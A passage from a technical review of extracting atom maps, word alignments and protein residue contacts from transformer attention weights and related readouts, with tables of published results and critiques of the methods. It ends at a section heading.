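RXNMapper's accuracy depends strongly on the type of reaction. On Pistachio, RXNMapper-P was wrong on 1.6% of reactions that remove a protecting group (a temporary attachment that shields part of a molecule), but on 16% of oxidations and 16% of reactions that form a ring containing nitrogen, oxygen or another element besides carbon.

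Rearrangements of the carbon skeleton are a common source of mapping errors. In a Cope rearrangement, a chain of six carbons with a double bond at each end breaks its middle bond, its two end carbons join, and the double bonds move inwards. The product is again a six-carbon chain with a double bond at each end, so it looks as though the chain stayed intact and a side group moved along it. Grandjean and colleagues found that the mappers typically make this mistake and that several or all of them missed most Cope-type examples. The true and false explanations each break one bond and form one in the skeleton, but the false one also requires a hydrogen to move the other way, which is easy to overlook in a notation that omits most hydrogens. Step 5 of RXNMapper's procedure also favours maps that keep neighbours together, which is wrong when the skeleton changes.

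Schwaller and colleagues report correct maps for three rearrangements that completely reorganise the carbon skeleton, including one from the synthesis of a natural product. At least three of the four other tools they tried failed on each reaction. These are selected examples, so they show that the readout can handle such reactions but not how often it does.

The other common failure is tracing an oxygen to the wrong reactant. In Mitsunobu reactions, the original RXNMapper often traced the ester's joining oxygen to the alcohol instead of the acid. LocalMapper made the same mistake in the example that Grandjean and colleagues show, while both retrained models got it right. In the Ugi reaction, which combines four molecules, RXNMapper mapped every atom correctly except one oxygen, which it traced to the aldehyde instead of the acid. Such a map has only one wrong atom, so its accuracy per link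 is still high, but it shows the wrong bond breaking, and a program that extracts reaction rules from it would get false ones.

RXNMapper gives each map a confidence score, but the score is of limited use. Chen and colleagues found that 98.1% of its maps matched the reference, but only 30.4% scored above 0.9. The score is the product of the values of the individual links, so it falls as molecules get larger. Of the maps above 0.9, 99.7% matched the reference, but the reference came from NameRXN, and RXNMapper shares some of its errors. LocalMapper's template check avoids this problem because it accepts a map only if a chemist has already approved the same pattern of bond changes. The check can be added to any mapper, including one that reads attention weights, but it requires chemists to review a few hundred templates.

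## Word alignments from language and translation models

A word alignment links the words of a sentence to their counterparts in a translation. It is a set of pairs (j, i), where j is a position in the source sentence and i a position in the translation, so a word can have several links or none. For the German "Ich habe sie gesehen" and the English "I saw her", the alignment is {(1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 2)}, because "habe" and "gesehen" together mean "saw". People use alignments to build bilingual dictionaries, copy hyperlinks and formatting into a translation, and find source words missing from a translation.

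Drawing the links by hand is slow, so most test sets are small. Of the six that Jalili Sabet and colleagues used to evaluate SimAlign, the Czech–English set has 2,500 sentences, but German–English has 508, French–English 447 and Hindi–English 90. The annotation rules also differ. The German–English set has 9,612 sure links and 921 possible ones, while French–English has 4,038 sure and 13,400 possible. This difference helps explain why alignment error rates are so much lower for French–English.

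Researchers extract word alignments from translation models and multilingual language models. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, without labels for which words correspond. An encoder reads the source sentence, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. The attention weights from decoder to encoder cover only source tokens, so they are the obvious place to look for alignments. Multilingual language models learn from text in many languages without even having paired sentences.

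### Off by one word

Bahdanau and colleagues had supported their reading of attention as alignment with four plotted sentences. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared attention weights with word alignments from fast-align in six translation directions. Fast-align is a statistical aligner that estimates from many sentence pairs which words translate each other and how far they tend to move. In five directions, the source word that fast-align chose also had the largest attention weight 72.5 to 78.0% of the time. From German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In a plotted German–English sentence, all the attention links were off by one position, although the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation and saw the same divergence with other training data.

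The scores in the other five directions are hard to interpret because the reference, fast-align, makes many mistakes. Jalili Sabet and colleagues measured its error rate at 29% on the hand-made German–English links. A 77% match with fast-align could mean that the attention weights are somewhat better or worse than it.

One possible source of the shift is that each row of the decoder's weights corresponds to both the word the decoder has just written, which it reads as input, and the next word, which it predicts. The table shows two hypothetical heads applied to "Das Haus ist klein".

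| Word read | Word predicted | Head A's largest weight | Head B's largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | Das | (end of sentence) |
| The | house | Haus | Das |
| house | is | ist | Haus |
| is | small | klein | ist |

Head A attends to the source word for the target word about to be predicted, and head B attends to the source word for the target word the decoder has just read. If the readout assigns each row of attention weights to the predicted word, head A's alignments are all correct and head B's are always one word behind. Assigning each row to the word just read makes head B's alignments correct for every word it covers.

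*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) describes both ways of assigning rows. In transformers, the first layers tend to align the word being read, and the last layers tend to align the predicted word. Aligning the word being read gives lower error rates but reveals less about why the model chose its next word. This could explain Koehn and Knowles's German–English result, but not why the other five directions showed no such shift. A careful readout includes scoring both assignments on the selection data.

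Another mismatch arises when the translation comes from a test set rather than from the model. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's example, the reference translation begins with "Commissioner", but the model would have written "Mr". The attention weights at that step reflect the model's preference for "Mr", whereas the annotation links a source word to "Commissioner".

### One layer that aligns and one head trained to

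Transformers have many heads in several layers, and for a time researchers commonly averaged all of them. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the eight heads within each decoder layer and linked each target word to the source word with the largest weight. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent.

| Language pair | Layer 1 (bottom) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (top) | All layers averaged |
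|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 90.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Romanian–English | 92.9 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 48.4 | 38.6 |
| English–French | 80.7 | 81.7 | 73.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 37.9 | 23.2 |

The first three of the six layers are nearly useless for alignment. The fifth is best for all three language pairs, so its lead can't be due to luck in choosing among layers. Averaging over all layers raises the German–English error rate from 32.6 to 55.8.

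Garg and colleagues then used the links from the fifth layer as training labels. They picked an arbitrary head in that layer and added a term to the training loss:

L = Lₜ + λLₐ, with Lₐ = −(1/I) Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

Lₜ is the ordinary translation loss, λ sets the balance between Lₜ and Lₐ, I is the number of target words, and A holds the head's attention weights. G holds the alignment labels, scaled so that each linked target word's row sums to 1. Lₐ is small when the head puts its weight on the linked source words. The other heads can still attend to whatever helps translation.

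Even with this loss, the head still has to align the word that the decoder is predicting and hasn't seen yet. So Garg and colleagues ran the decoder twice in training. The first run hides later target words and trains translation, and the second shows the whole target sentence and trains the alignment head. This change brought the largest drop in the error rate and didn't reduce translation quality.

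Jalili Sabet and colleagues list an error rate of 20% for the trained head on German–English, compared with 21% for GIZA++, an older and widely used statistical aligner. On English–French, the head's error rate is 8% and GIZA++'s is 6%. When Garg and colleagues used GIZA++'s links as labels instead of their own, the head had significantly lower error rates than GIZA++ on all three language pairs. Such a head is a good alignment tool, but because it was trained to align, its weights don't show what translation training alone produces.

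### Weights at the end of the sentence

Even in the best layer, many target words link to the source sentence's end-of-sentence marker or final full stop. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied a German–English transformer with 6 layers of 4 heads. Links to these two tokens cause 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer when each row of attention weights is assigned to the word being predicted, and 38.7% when it is assigned to the word being read.

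The value vectors explain why these links appear. The end marker's value vector is close to zero in every head, so a head that gives the marker a weight of 0.9 takes very little from the source sentence. The decoder adds the attention output to its representation of the translation so far, so in such a step the next word depends mostly on that translation. For example, once the model has written "ladies and", it can predict "gentlemen" with little information from the German.

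To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little noise to the vectors of the source words, or to those of the target words already written, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. The words that depended heavily on the earlier translation, such as "Gentlemen", were also the ones with large weights on the end of the source sentence. They conclude that the weights fail as alignments but largely explain the predictions if one accounts for the size of the value vectors. The evidence is somewhat indirect because they disturbed the inputs rather than the weights, and they worked out the details on a single sentence.

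Deleting the end marker's column would fix only some of the errors. In one of five models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained from different random starting values, the full stop, rather than the end marker, had the near-zero value vector. The full stop has a counterpart in the translation, so a readout can't just drop it.

### Comparing vectors instead of reading weights

SimAlign aligns words by comparing token vectors, not by reading attention weights. It runs a sentence and its translation through a multilingual model such as multilingual BERT, which was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, and takes each token's vector from the eighth of the twelve layers. In its basic form, it links a token in one sentence to a token in the other if each is the other's most similar token. Jalili Sabet and colleagues chose the eighth layer because it aligned best, and suggest that vectors in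 earlier layers contain too little context while those in the last layers are too specialised for filling in masked words.

The table compares this method with two statistical aligners, GIZA++ and the newer eflomal. XLM-R is another multilingual model, trained on web text in 100 languages. The scores are F1 for alignments between word pieces. The second column gives the number of sentence pairs available to the statistical aligners.

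| English paired with | Sentence pairs | GIZA++ | eflomal | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 646,000 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| German | 1,920,000 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Persian | 600,000 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| French | 1,130,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Romanian | 50,000 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

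The multilingual models match or beat the statistical aligners on every pair except Romanian, even though the aligners had the advantage of training on the test sentences. When Jalili Sabet and colleagues added up to 37 million German–English sentence pairs from the web to the aligners' training data, fast-align improved slightly but did not catch up with the multilingual models, and eflomal got worse, probably because many of the pairs were poor translations.

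Some of the multilingual models' success does not depend on context. Jalili Sabet and colleagues also tested fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, after matching its vectors across languages without a dictionary. On whole words, fastText scored 0.60 on German, 0.70 on Czech and 0.49 on Hindi, while multilingual BERT scored 0.79, 0.87 and 0.54. Context therefore adds 17 to 19 points for the two European languages but only 5 for Hindi.

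The advantage over statistical aligners is largest where word order differs. German often puts verbs at the end of a clause, and the statistical aligner eflomal is biased toward links between words at similar relative positions. In one sentence it linked "hat" to "time" instead of "has". On auxiliary verbs such as "hat", eflomal scored 0.63 at the word level, against 0.71 for multilingual BERT.

Dou and Neubig's aligner, awesome-align, works similarly but can improve the vectors by further training on sentence pairs. The next table compares the methods' alignment error rates in percent.

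| Method | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of a translation model, fifth layer (Garg and colleagues) | 32.6 | 17.0 |
| One head trained to align (Garg and colleagues) | 20 | 8 |
| GIZA++ | 21 | 6 |
| SimAlign with multilingual BERT | 19 | 6 |
| awesome-align, before further training | 17.4 | 5.6 |

The first row seems to use only one translation direction, while the vector methods keep links that both directions support. Even with one direction, Dou and Neubig's error rates were lower than those of the attention readout, though only slightly on French. The comparison also uses different models, so showing that vectors are a better source of links than weights would require reading both from the same multilingual model. For someone who only needs alignments, the vector methods are still the better starting point because they don't require labelled links for finding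 an attention head.

### Alignment heads in large language models

Most current language models have no separate encoder. The source sentence is in the prompt and the translation follows it, so the attention weights from the translation to the source form one block of a much larger table. An early attempt to read alignments from that block failed. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged the weights over all 32 layers of a language model fine-tuned for translation. In the German–English sentence it plots, the tokens of the translation tend to attend to the same source token, "in". This is evidence against averaging over all layers, which also did badly in Garg and colleagues' translation models, but the average could still hide a few heads that align well.

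In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found alignment heads in every language model they studied. These are a small share of all heads, and largely the same ones serve different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. During pretraining, the number of alignment heads rose quickly, stabilised and then fell.

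However, not all heads that matter for translation align words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found heads whose removal damages translation between Chinese and English, then examined their attention weights. Some heads attend mostly to source words, some attend to cues such as the word "English" or a colon in the prompt, and others spread their weights evenly over the context.

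The live translation system in *AlignAtt4LLM* uses alignment heads to decide how much of a draft translation to accept. Its developers chose eight heads for each language pair using word alignments from another language model, GPT-5-mini. For each drafted token, the system averages the heads' attention rows, smooths the result over seven neighbouring source tokens, and finds the peak. It stops accepting the draft when the peak lies more than a small margin beyond the words the speaker has finished. Because of the smoothing and the margin, finding the right neighbourhood matters more than finding the exact word.

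At a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.8 on BLEU for English to German, compared with 22.4 for the organisers' baseline. For English to Chinese, it scored 36.0, compared with the baseline's 40.9. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the choice of heads contributed.

### Retrieval-transition heads

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for heads that align words while a model answers a question in another language. They hid a short statement, the needle, in a long English text and had the model answer a question about it in, for example, German. When the model writes "Tasse", a head gets a hit if its largest weight falls on "cup" in the needle. A head's score is its number of hits divided by the number of tokens under evaluation, and it counts as a retrieval-transition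 head if it scores at least 0.01, a very low threshold. The comparison group is ordinary retrieval heads, which attend to the same word in the same language.

Patel and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to decide which words correspond, such as "Tasse" and "cup". An annotator fluent in English and Chinese checked its links in 50 examples with 1,644 Chinese word pieces, judging every piece, including those the aligner had left unlinked, to catch missing links. Precision was 0.67 and F1 was 0.76. Recall is 0.89 in the main text but 0.87 in the appendix. A common error was linking the needle to remarks that the translating model had added, although they translated nothing in it.

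A third of the links were thus wrong, but this had little effect on which heads ranked highest. With GPT-4.1 as the aligner, the top 25 heads of Qwen2.5-7B were the same for English, and 23 of 25 were the same for Chinese. But the two language models might make the same kind of mistake, such as linking stray remarks to the needle, which would favour heads that keep attending to the needle whatever the model is writing. The test material is also narrow, since the 600 examples vary the length of the text and the position of the needle but use only three needles.

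Retrieval-transition heads and retrieval heads are mostly different heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups share only two of their top 15 heads for English, German and Swahili. The strongest retrieval-transition heads are in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads are in the last three.

Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models on school arithmetic (MGSM) and on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-ProX). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over languages.

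| Model and test | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |

The heads matter, but these tests don't show that they matter because they align words across languages. Question and answer were in the same language, and the largest drop from masking the heads came in English, where Llama's accuracy on MGSM fell from 73.2% to 3.6%. Patel and colleagues explain this with an internal representation shared by all languages, from which these heads produce the words of the output language. The heads could equally do something more general that the alignment score picks up. With these heads masked, Qwen often fell into repetition or nonsense.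 Among the German MMLU-ProX questions that it got wrong under both kinds of masking, this happened in 64% of cases with these heads masked and 13% with the retrieval heads masked. The first share was even higher in Afrikaans and Swahili.

Another doubt is whether the masking removed the heads' output. Patel and colleagues describe replacing all of a head's scores with the same large negative number before the softmax, so that the weights approach zero. But the softmax of equal scores gives equal weights, whatever the size of the scores. If the code follows this description, a masked head still adds an average of the value vectors to the model's calculations. The random heads were masked the same way, so the ranking of the groups probably holds, but some of the damage may come from this average and not from losing what the heads normally do.

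## Residue contacts from protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters and call each position a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, so residues far apart in the string can end up side by side. As before, two residues are in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms of each other in the measured structure. Long-range contacts, between residues at least 24 positions apart, are the most informative about the overall fold. Protein language models are transformers trained on these strings, usually by filling in hidden residues, with no information about the proteins' shapes. Some of their attention heads nevertheless link residues that are in contact.

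### Why contacting residues vary together

Suppose a negatively charged residue at position 10 touches a positively charged one at position 50. If a mutation makes position 10 positive, the two residues repel and the protein may no longer fold. The mutation is more likely to persist if position 50 also changes, for example to a negative residue. Positions 10 and 50 therefore tend to vary together among related proteins, which biologists call coevolution. To find such pairs, they build a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column, and look for columns that vary together.

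Residues that don't touch also covary. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C vary together. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.64 for A and C. Since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the connection through B explains the whole correlation between A and C. Inverting the covariance matrix accounts for such indirect connections across all positions at once, and the entry for A and C in the inverse is exactly 0.

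In real proteins, each residue is one of 20 amino acids, so each position takes up 20 columns of zeros and ones, and each pair of positions has a 20 × 20 block of couplings. The contact score is the square root of the sum of the block's squared entries, adjusted by the average product correction. Potts models estimate similar couplings with a different fitting procedure. Both methods need an alignment of many related proteins, whereas most protein language models take a single sequence as input.

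The same dependence can help a masked model predict a hidden residue. If position 10 is masked, the residue at position 50 narrows the options, so a head that attends from 10 to 50 improves the prediction.

### Contact heads

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, examined five transformers trained on 31 million to 2.1 billion protein sequences. They ran 5,000 proteins with known structures through each model and measured how often attention weights above 0.3 linked residues in contact, counting only contacts at least 6 positions apart in the chain. In the best head of ProtBert-BFD, a BERT-type model with 30 layers of 16 heads, 63.2% of these weights fell on contacts, compared with 1.3% of all residue pairs. The best heads of the other four models reached 44.5 to 58.5%. In all five models, the best heads were in the deepest layers.

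The 63.2% is the precision of the head's strongest weights, so it doesn't show how many of a protein's contacts the head finds. A head needed only 100 strong weights across all 5,000 proteins to be included in the analysis. A head would also exceed the 1.3% baseline if it simply favoured pairs of residues that are fairly close in the chain, where contacts are more common.

As a control, Vig and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in each row. This preserves how concentrated a row is but destroys any preference for certain distances, so it can't rule out such a preference as the explanation. They also tried models with random weights and models trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced attention weights above 0.3. They describe their analyses as purely associative and don't claim that the models' predictions depend on these heads.

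Two studies from 2021 used attention weights to predict contacts. According to Thorstenson, Rao and colleagues fitted a sparse logistic regression to ESM-1b, a masked protein model with 33 layers of 20 heads. For residues i and j, such a regression computes

p(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀ − Σₖ bₖSᵏᵢⱼ))

where Sᵏ is the table of head k after combining the two directions and applying the average product correction, and the b's are fitted numbers. The penalty on their size left about 102 of the 660 heads with a non-zero weight. The regression's top-L/2 long-range precision was 0.533. A plain average of ten heads picked by the regression did better than the regression itself.

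According to Thorstenson, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 6 of the 480 heads in ProtBert-BFD carry most of the contact signal. Vig and colleagues found their best head in the same model. When such counts come from a regression, they depend on the penalty and should not be taken too literally. Thorstenson fitted a regression to a later model, ESM-2, and found that a weak penalty kept 592 of 660 heads and a strong one kept 54, but the precision differed by only about one percentage point.

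### Changing the input: the Categorical Jacobian

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) extracts contacts from ESM-2 without using attention weights or labelled structures. ESM-2 is a family of masked protein models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The method, called the Categorical Jacobian, changes one residue at a time and measures how the model's predictions change at every other position.

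1. Run the model on the protein and record its score for each of the 20 amino acids at every position. (A softmax turns these scores into probabilities.)
2. Replace the first residue with a different amino acid, run the model again and record the change in every score.
3. Repeat this for all 20 amino acids at all L positions. Each pair of positions now has a 20 × 20 block of changes.
4. Centre each block so that its rows and columns average 0, combine it with the block for the opposite direction, and take its size.
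5. Apply the average product correction to the resulting L × L table.

Centring removes changes that don't affect the probabilities. Suppose there were only two amino acids, K and E, and position i held E. Changing it to K lowers the score of K at position j by 1 and raises the score of E by 1. The block has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 0). After centring, its entries are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and its size is 1. If the change had raised both scores by 1 instead, the softmax would give the same probabilities, and the centred block would be all zeros.

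A Jacobian is a table of how outputs respond to changes in inputs. Computing one usually involves tiny changes, but these hardly affected ESM-2's output. Accuracy improved with larger changes and was best when the method replaced the amino acid entirely, which is why it is called the categorical Jacobian. Applied to a Potts or inverse-covariance model, the procedure returns that model's own couplings, so Zhang and colleagues could score ESM-2 and the classical method in the same way.

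Zhang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and 1,431 proteins, each with more than 1,000 related sequences to align. The average top-L/2 long-range precision was 0.80 for the Jacobian and 0.67 for the inverse-covariance method. ESM-2's contact head, a small supervised predictor trained on known structures, reached 0.87. Thorstenson's preprint attributes the 0.80 to a smaller ESM-2 and the top L pairs, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' paper. Thorstenson measured 0.742 for the 3-billion-parameter model on 200 of the proteins, using a cut-off of 8 ångströms instead of the original 10.

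A high Jacobian score shows that the amino acid at one position affects the model's prediction at another, by any route through the network, whereas a high attention weight shows only that one head takes information from a position, which may not affect the prediction.

### Averaging ten heads on new proteins

Thorstenson asked whether the Jacobian's many runs are necessary. For a protein with 200 residues, the Jacobian takes 3,801 runs, one with the original sequence and 19 for each position, with that residue changed, but a single run gives the attention weights of all heads. Thorstenson's method ranks every head by its precision on ten proteins with known structures, then averages the ten best heads' corrected tables with equal weight. On the same hardware, it was about 150 times as fast as the Jacobian for a 35-million-parameter model and about 1,600 times as fast for the 3-billion-parameter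 one.

The main test used the clean set described earlier, with ten proteins for choosing the heads and 29 others for scoring. The table shows top-L/2 long-range precision for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on those 29 proteins and on the 200 older ones.

| Readout | Labelled proteins needed | Older benchmark (200 proteins) | Clean set (29 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | 0 | not reported | 0.163 |
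| Average of the heads in the last 10 layers | 0 | not reported | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0 | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| Best single head | 10 | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Average of the best ten heads | 10 | 0.762 | 0.459 |
| Sparse regression over all heads | 50 | not reported | 0.457 |

On the clean set, the average of ten heads beats the Jacobian by 9 percentage points, compared with 3 on the older benchmark. The comparison slightly favors the heads, because they were chosen with labels and the Jacobian needs none. The attention averages in the table that use no labels do worse than the Jacobian. The labels matter more than the way of combining heads, since the regression and the plain average score almost the same.

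Thorstenson says the last comparison used 50 labelled proteins from the older benchmark for both methods, but averaging ten heads gets exactly the same score as when the heads were chosen on ten clean proteins. Either both selections found the same ten heads, or the preprint reused the earlier score, in which case the two methods used different labelled proteins.

The average of ten heads also beat the Jacobian in other models, though the margin varied. It was 9.4 points in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and 5.9 points in both ESM-1b and ProtT5-XL. (ProtT5-XL has no suitable output scores, so Thorstenson measured changes in its token vectors instead.) In ESM-1b, averaging ten heads was only 0.8 points better than using the best single head. Every readout did badly on 16 especially hard proteins from a structure-prediction contest. For the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the average of ten heads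 scored 0.166 on these proteins and the Jacobian scored 0.103.

Thorstenson also proposes a rule for choosing how many heads to average, based on how often the best head overall is also the best head for an individual protein. If this happens for more than 65% of proteins, three heads or fewer should be enough, and if it happens for fewer than half, the best number should be seven to ten. Thorstenson names one exception, but the preprint's appendix shows more. Six of the nine models are above 65%, and three of these (the ESM-2 models with 35 million, 150 million and 3 billion parameters) did best with 7 to 20 heads. Trying several numbers of heads on the selection proteins is safer than relying on the rule.

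### What the drop on new proteins means

The average of ten heads lost 30 points between the older benchmark and the clean set, and the Jacobian lost 36. Thorstenson treats these losses as upper bounds on the effect of leakage, and there is reason to expect the new proteins to be harder.

The older benchmark includes only proteins with more than 1,000 related sequences, while the clean set excludes every protein with a close match in the database. Zhang and colleagues note that ESM-2's accuracy depends strongly on how many relatives of a protein were in the training data. Even a model that had memorised none of the test proteins would have had less coevolution to learn from for the clean set. Separating the effect of memorisation from that of coevolution would require old and new proteins with similar numbers of relatives.

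The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 led the 650-million-parameter one by 2.8 points on the older benchmark but by only 0.4 on the clean set. Thorstenson attributes part of the 2.8-point lead to memorisation. But the clean set has only 29 proteins, so a real advantage of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

Similar problems arise with RNA language models. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the Categorical Jacobian gives noisy results on these models, and that memorisation affects the structure-prediction tasks commonly used to compare them.

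Supervised structure predictors are more accurate than these readouts, so they are a better choice for someone who only needs a protein's contacts. Thorstenson puts ESMFold, which builds on ESM-2, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on recent benchmarks. The readouts are useful for finding out what a model has learned from sequences alone.

### Next-token models

The contact signal almost disappeared in the two next-token models that Thorstenson tested, ProGen2-xlarge and ProGen2-large. In ProGen2-xlarge, which has 6.4 billion parameters, the best head scored 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for the much smaller ESM-2. Averaging ten heads lowered this to 0.112, and the version of the Jacobian that measures changes in token vectors scored 0.056. In ProGen2-large, the best head scored 0.033 on 50 proteins from the older benchmark.

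One possible explanation is the training task. To fill in a hidden residue, a masked model can use contact partners on either side, while a next-token model can use only those earlier in the chain. A next-token model can still use the first residue of a contact pair to predict the second, so its training should reward some attention to contacts. Thorstenson presents the link to next-token training only as an association. Both next-token models come from the same family, and they also differ from the masked models in architecture, training data and year of release.

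The readout might also need adapting because, as with translation, the weights that help to predict a residue may be in the row of the residue before it. A careful test would score contacts using both the residue's own row and the previous one. A shift of one position is unlikely to explain the whole collapse, because the neighbours of two touching residues are often in contact themselves.

### Stored pairs of sequence motifs

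High precision shows that a model's predicted contacts match measured structures, but not how the model predicts them. Zhang and colleagues considered three ways ESM-2 might do this. It could have learned the physics of folding, stored a coevolution model for each protein family, or stored smaller models for pairs of short sequence motifs that recur in many families.

To test the first possibility, they collected 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded region because of alternative splicing. Many of these variants probably don't fold stably. Three structure predictors, including ESMFold, generally gave them the same shape as in the complete protein, exposing hydrophobic patches that the missing part would normally cover. These predictions are implausible, but they haven't been proven wrong because the variants have no measured structures.

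To compare the other two, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein from ESM-2 except two 11-residue segments that touch each other. They then revealed more of the chain and checked when the contact head recovered the contacts. For segments close together in the chain, it recovered half of the pairs once about 16 residues on each side were visible. Revealing the same number of residues at random positions was about a third as effective.

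For many pairs, ESM-2 recovered the contacts abruptly as more neighbouring residues were made visible. In the protein SusD, it missed the contact between two helices around residues 225 and 421 when 13 neighbouring residues were visible on each side, but recovered it fully with 14. This suggests that ESM-2 needs only enough of the surrounding sequence to recognise a motif, not the whole protein. Zhang and colleagues concede that the visible stretches may sometimes have been enough to identify the complete protein.

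They also estimated how much storage each option would take. With 20,000 families, proteins of 256 residues and 400 numbers for each pair of positions, storing every pair once would take about 260 billion numbers. If each residue has at most four partners worth storing, about 4 billion are enough. ESM-2's improvements start to level off at around 3 billion parameters. The closeness of these two figures is suggestive, but the estimate rests on rough assumptions, and a network need not use one parameter for each stored number.

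### Renaming every amino acid

Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested a stronger version of the coevolution explanation in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*. If contacts come only from how the columns of an alignment vary together, the names of the amino acids shouldn't matter. Replacing every A with W, every W with G and so on, consistently across all related proteins, changes the letters but leaves the pattern of variation intact.

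For the inverse-covariance method, this follows from a short proof. Let C be the covariance matrix of the alignment's zero-and-one columns, and let λ be a small constant that stabilises the inversion. Renaming reorders the 20 columns of each position in the same way, which turns C into QᵀCQ for a permutation matrix Q. Then

(QᵀCQ + λI)⁻¹ = Qᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹Q

so each block of couplings has the same entries in a different order. Its size stays the same, and so does the contact score. The proof requires that λ is the same for all amino acids and that gaps in the alignment remain gaps. When Batra and Keluskar let λ vary by up to 50% between amino acids, only 85% of the top-scoring pairs stayed the same. They also proved the invariance for a common type of Potts model.

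They then renamed the amino acids in nine proteins of 51 to 164 residues and extracted contacts from ESM-2 before and after, using the Categorical Jacobian rather than attention weights. They measured overlap, the share of the model's original top L/2 pairs that were still in the top L/2 after renaming. They included pairs as close as 12 positions apart because the proteins are short. Overlap compares the model with itself, so it doesn't depend on whether the original contacts were right.

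One kind of renaming assigned new letters at random, while another swapped letters only between amino acids with similar chemistry, such as the positively charged K and R. The table gives the average overlap, where 1 means the predicted contacts are identical.

| Model | Renaming | 2 amino acids | 6 | 10 | All that can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | Random | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
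| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | Among similar | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | Random | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| MSA Transformer | Among similar | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY (120 million parameters) | Random | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| AMPLIFY (120 million parameters) | Among similar | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Inverse covariance | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

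In the last column, random renaming changes all 20 amino acids. Renaming among similar ones can change only 15, because the other five have no close counterpart. An overlap of 0.015 is about what randomly chosen pairs would give. Larger versions of ESM-2 did no better under random renaming (0.042 at 8 million parameters and 0.035 at 3 billion), but they did better under renaming among similar amino acids.

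The collapse also reduces accuracy. On ubiquitin, a small protein with a well-known structure, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053 after random renaming, while the inverse-covariance method stayed at 0.316.

The number of changed positions doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of renaming. In cytochrome c, exchanges among similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved about 70% of the original contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%. Averages hide large differences between proteins. Exchanges among similar amino acids preserved 67.5% of the contacts in ubiquitin but only 7.1% in protein G, which has 56 residues.

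Batra and Keluskar call this dependence on particular letters "alphabet anchoring". The attention weights studied by Vig and colleagues also depend on letters. In one of their models, 16 of the 20 amino acids each had a head that put more than 25% of its attention on that amino acid. Amino acids that often replace each other in evolution also tended to receive similar attention across heads (correlation 0.73).

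### Does the test reach attention weights?

Most of Batra and Keluskar's results come from the Jacobian, so they don't directly show what happens to contacts extracted from attention. Their Appendix E repeats the test with ESM-2's contact head. Random renaming reduced the overlap to 0.028, and swapping similar amino acids left it at 0.793.

The appendix doesn't specify the contact head's input. Zhang and colleagues write that it was trained on attention matrices, although elsewhere in the paper they describe it more loosely as trained on top of ESM-2's embeddings. If the first, more specific description is right, the result extends to a fitted combination of attention heads but doesn't show how single heads behave. Running Thorstenson's ten heads on the renamed proteins would be an easy way to test that.

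### Are renamed proteins a fair test?

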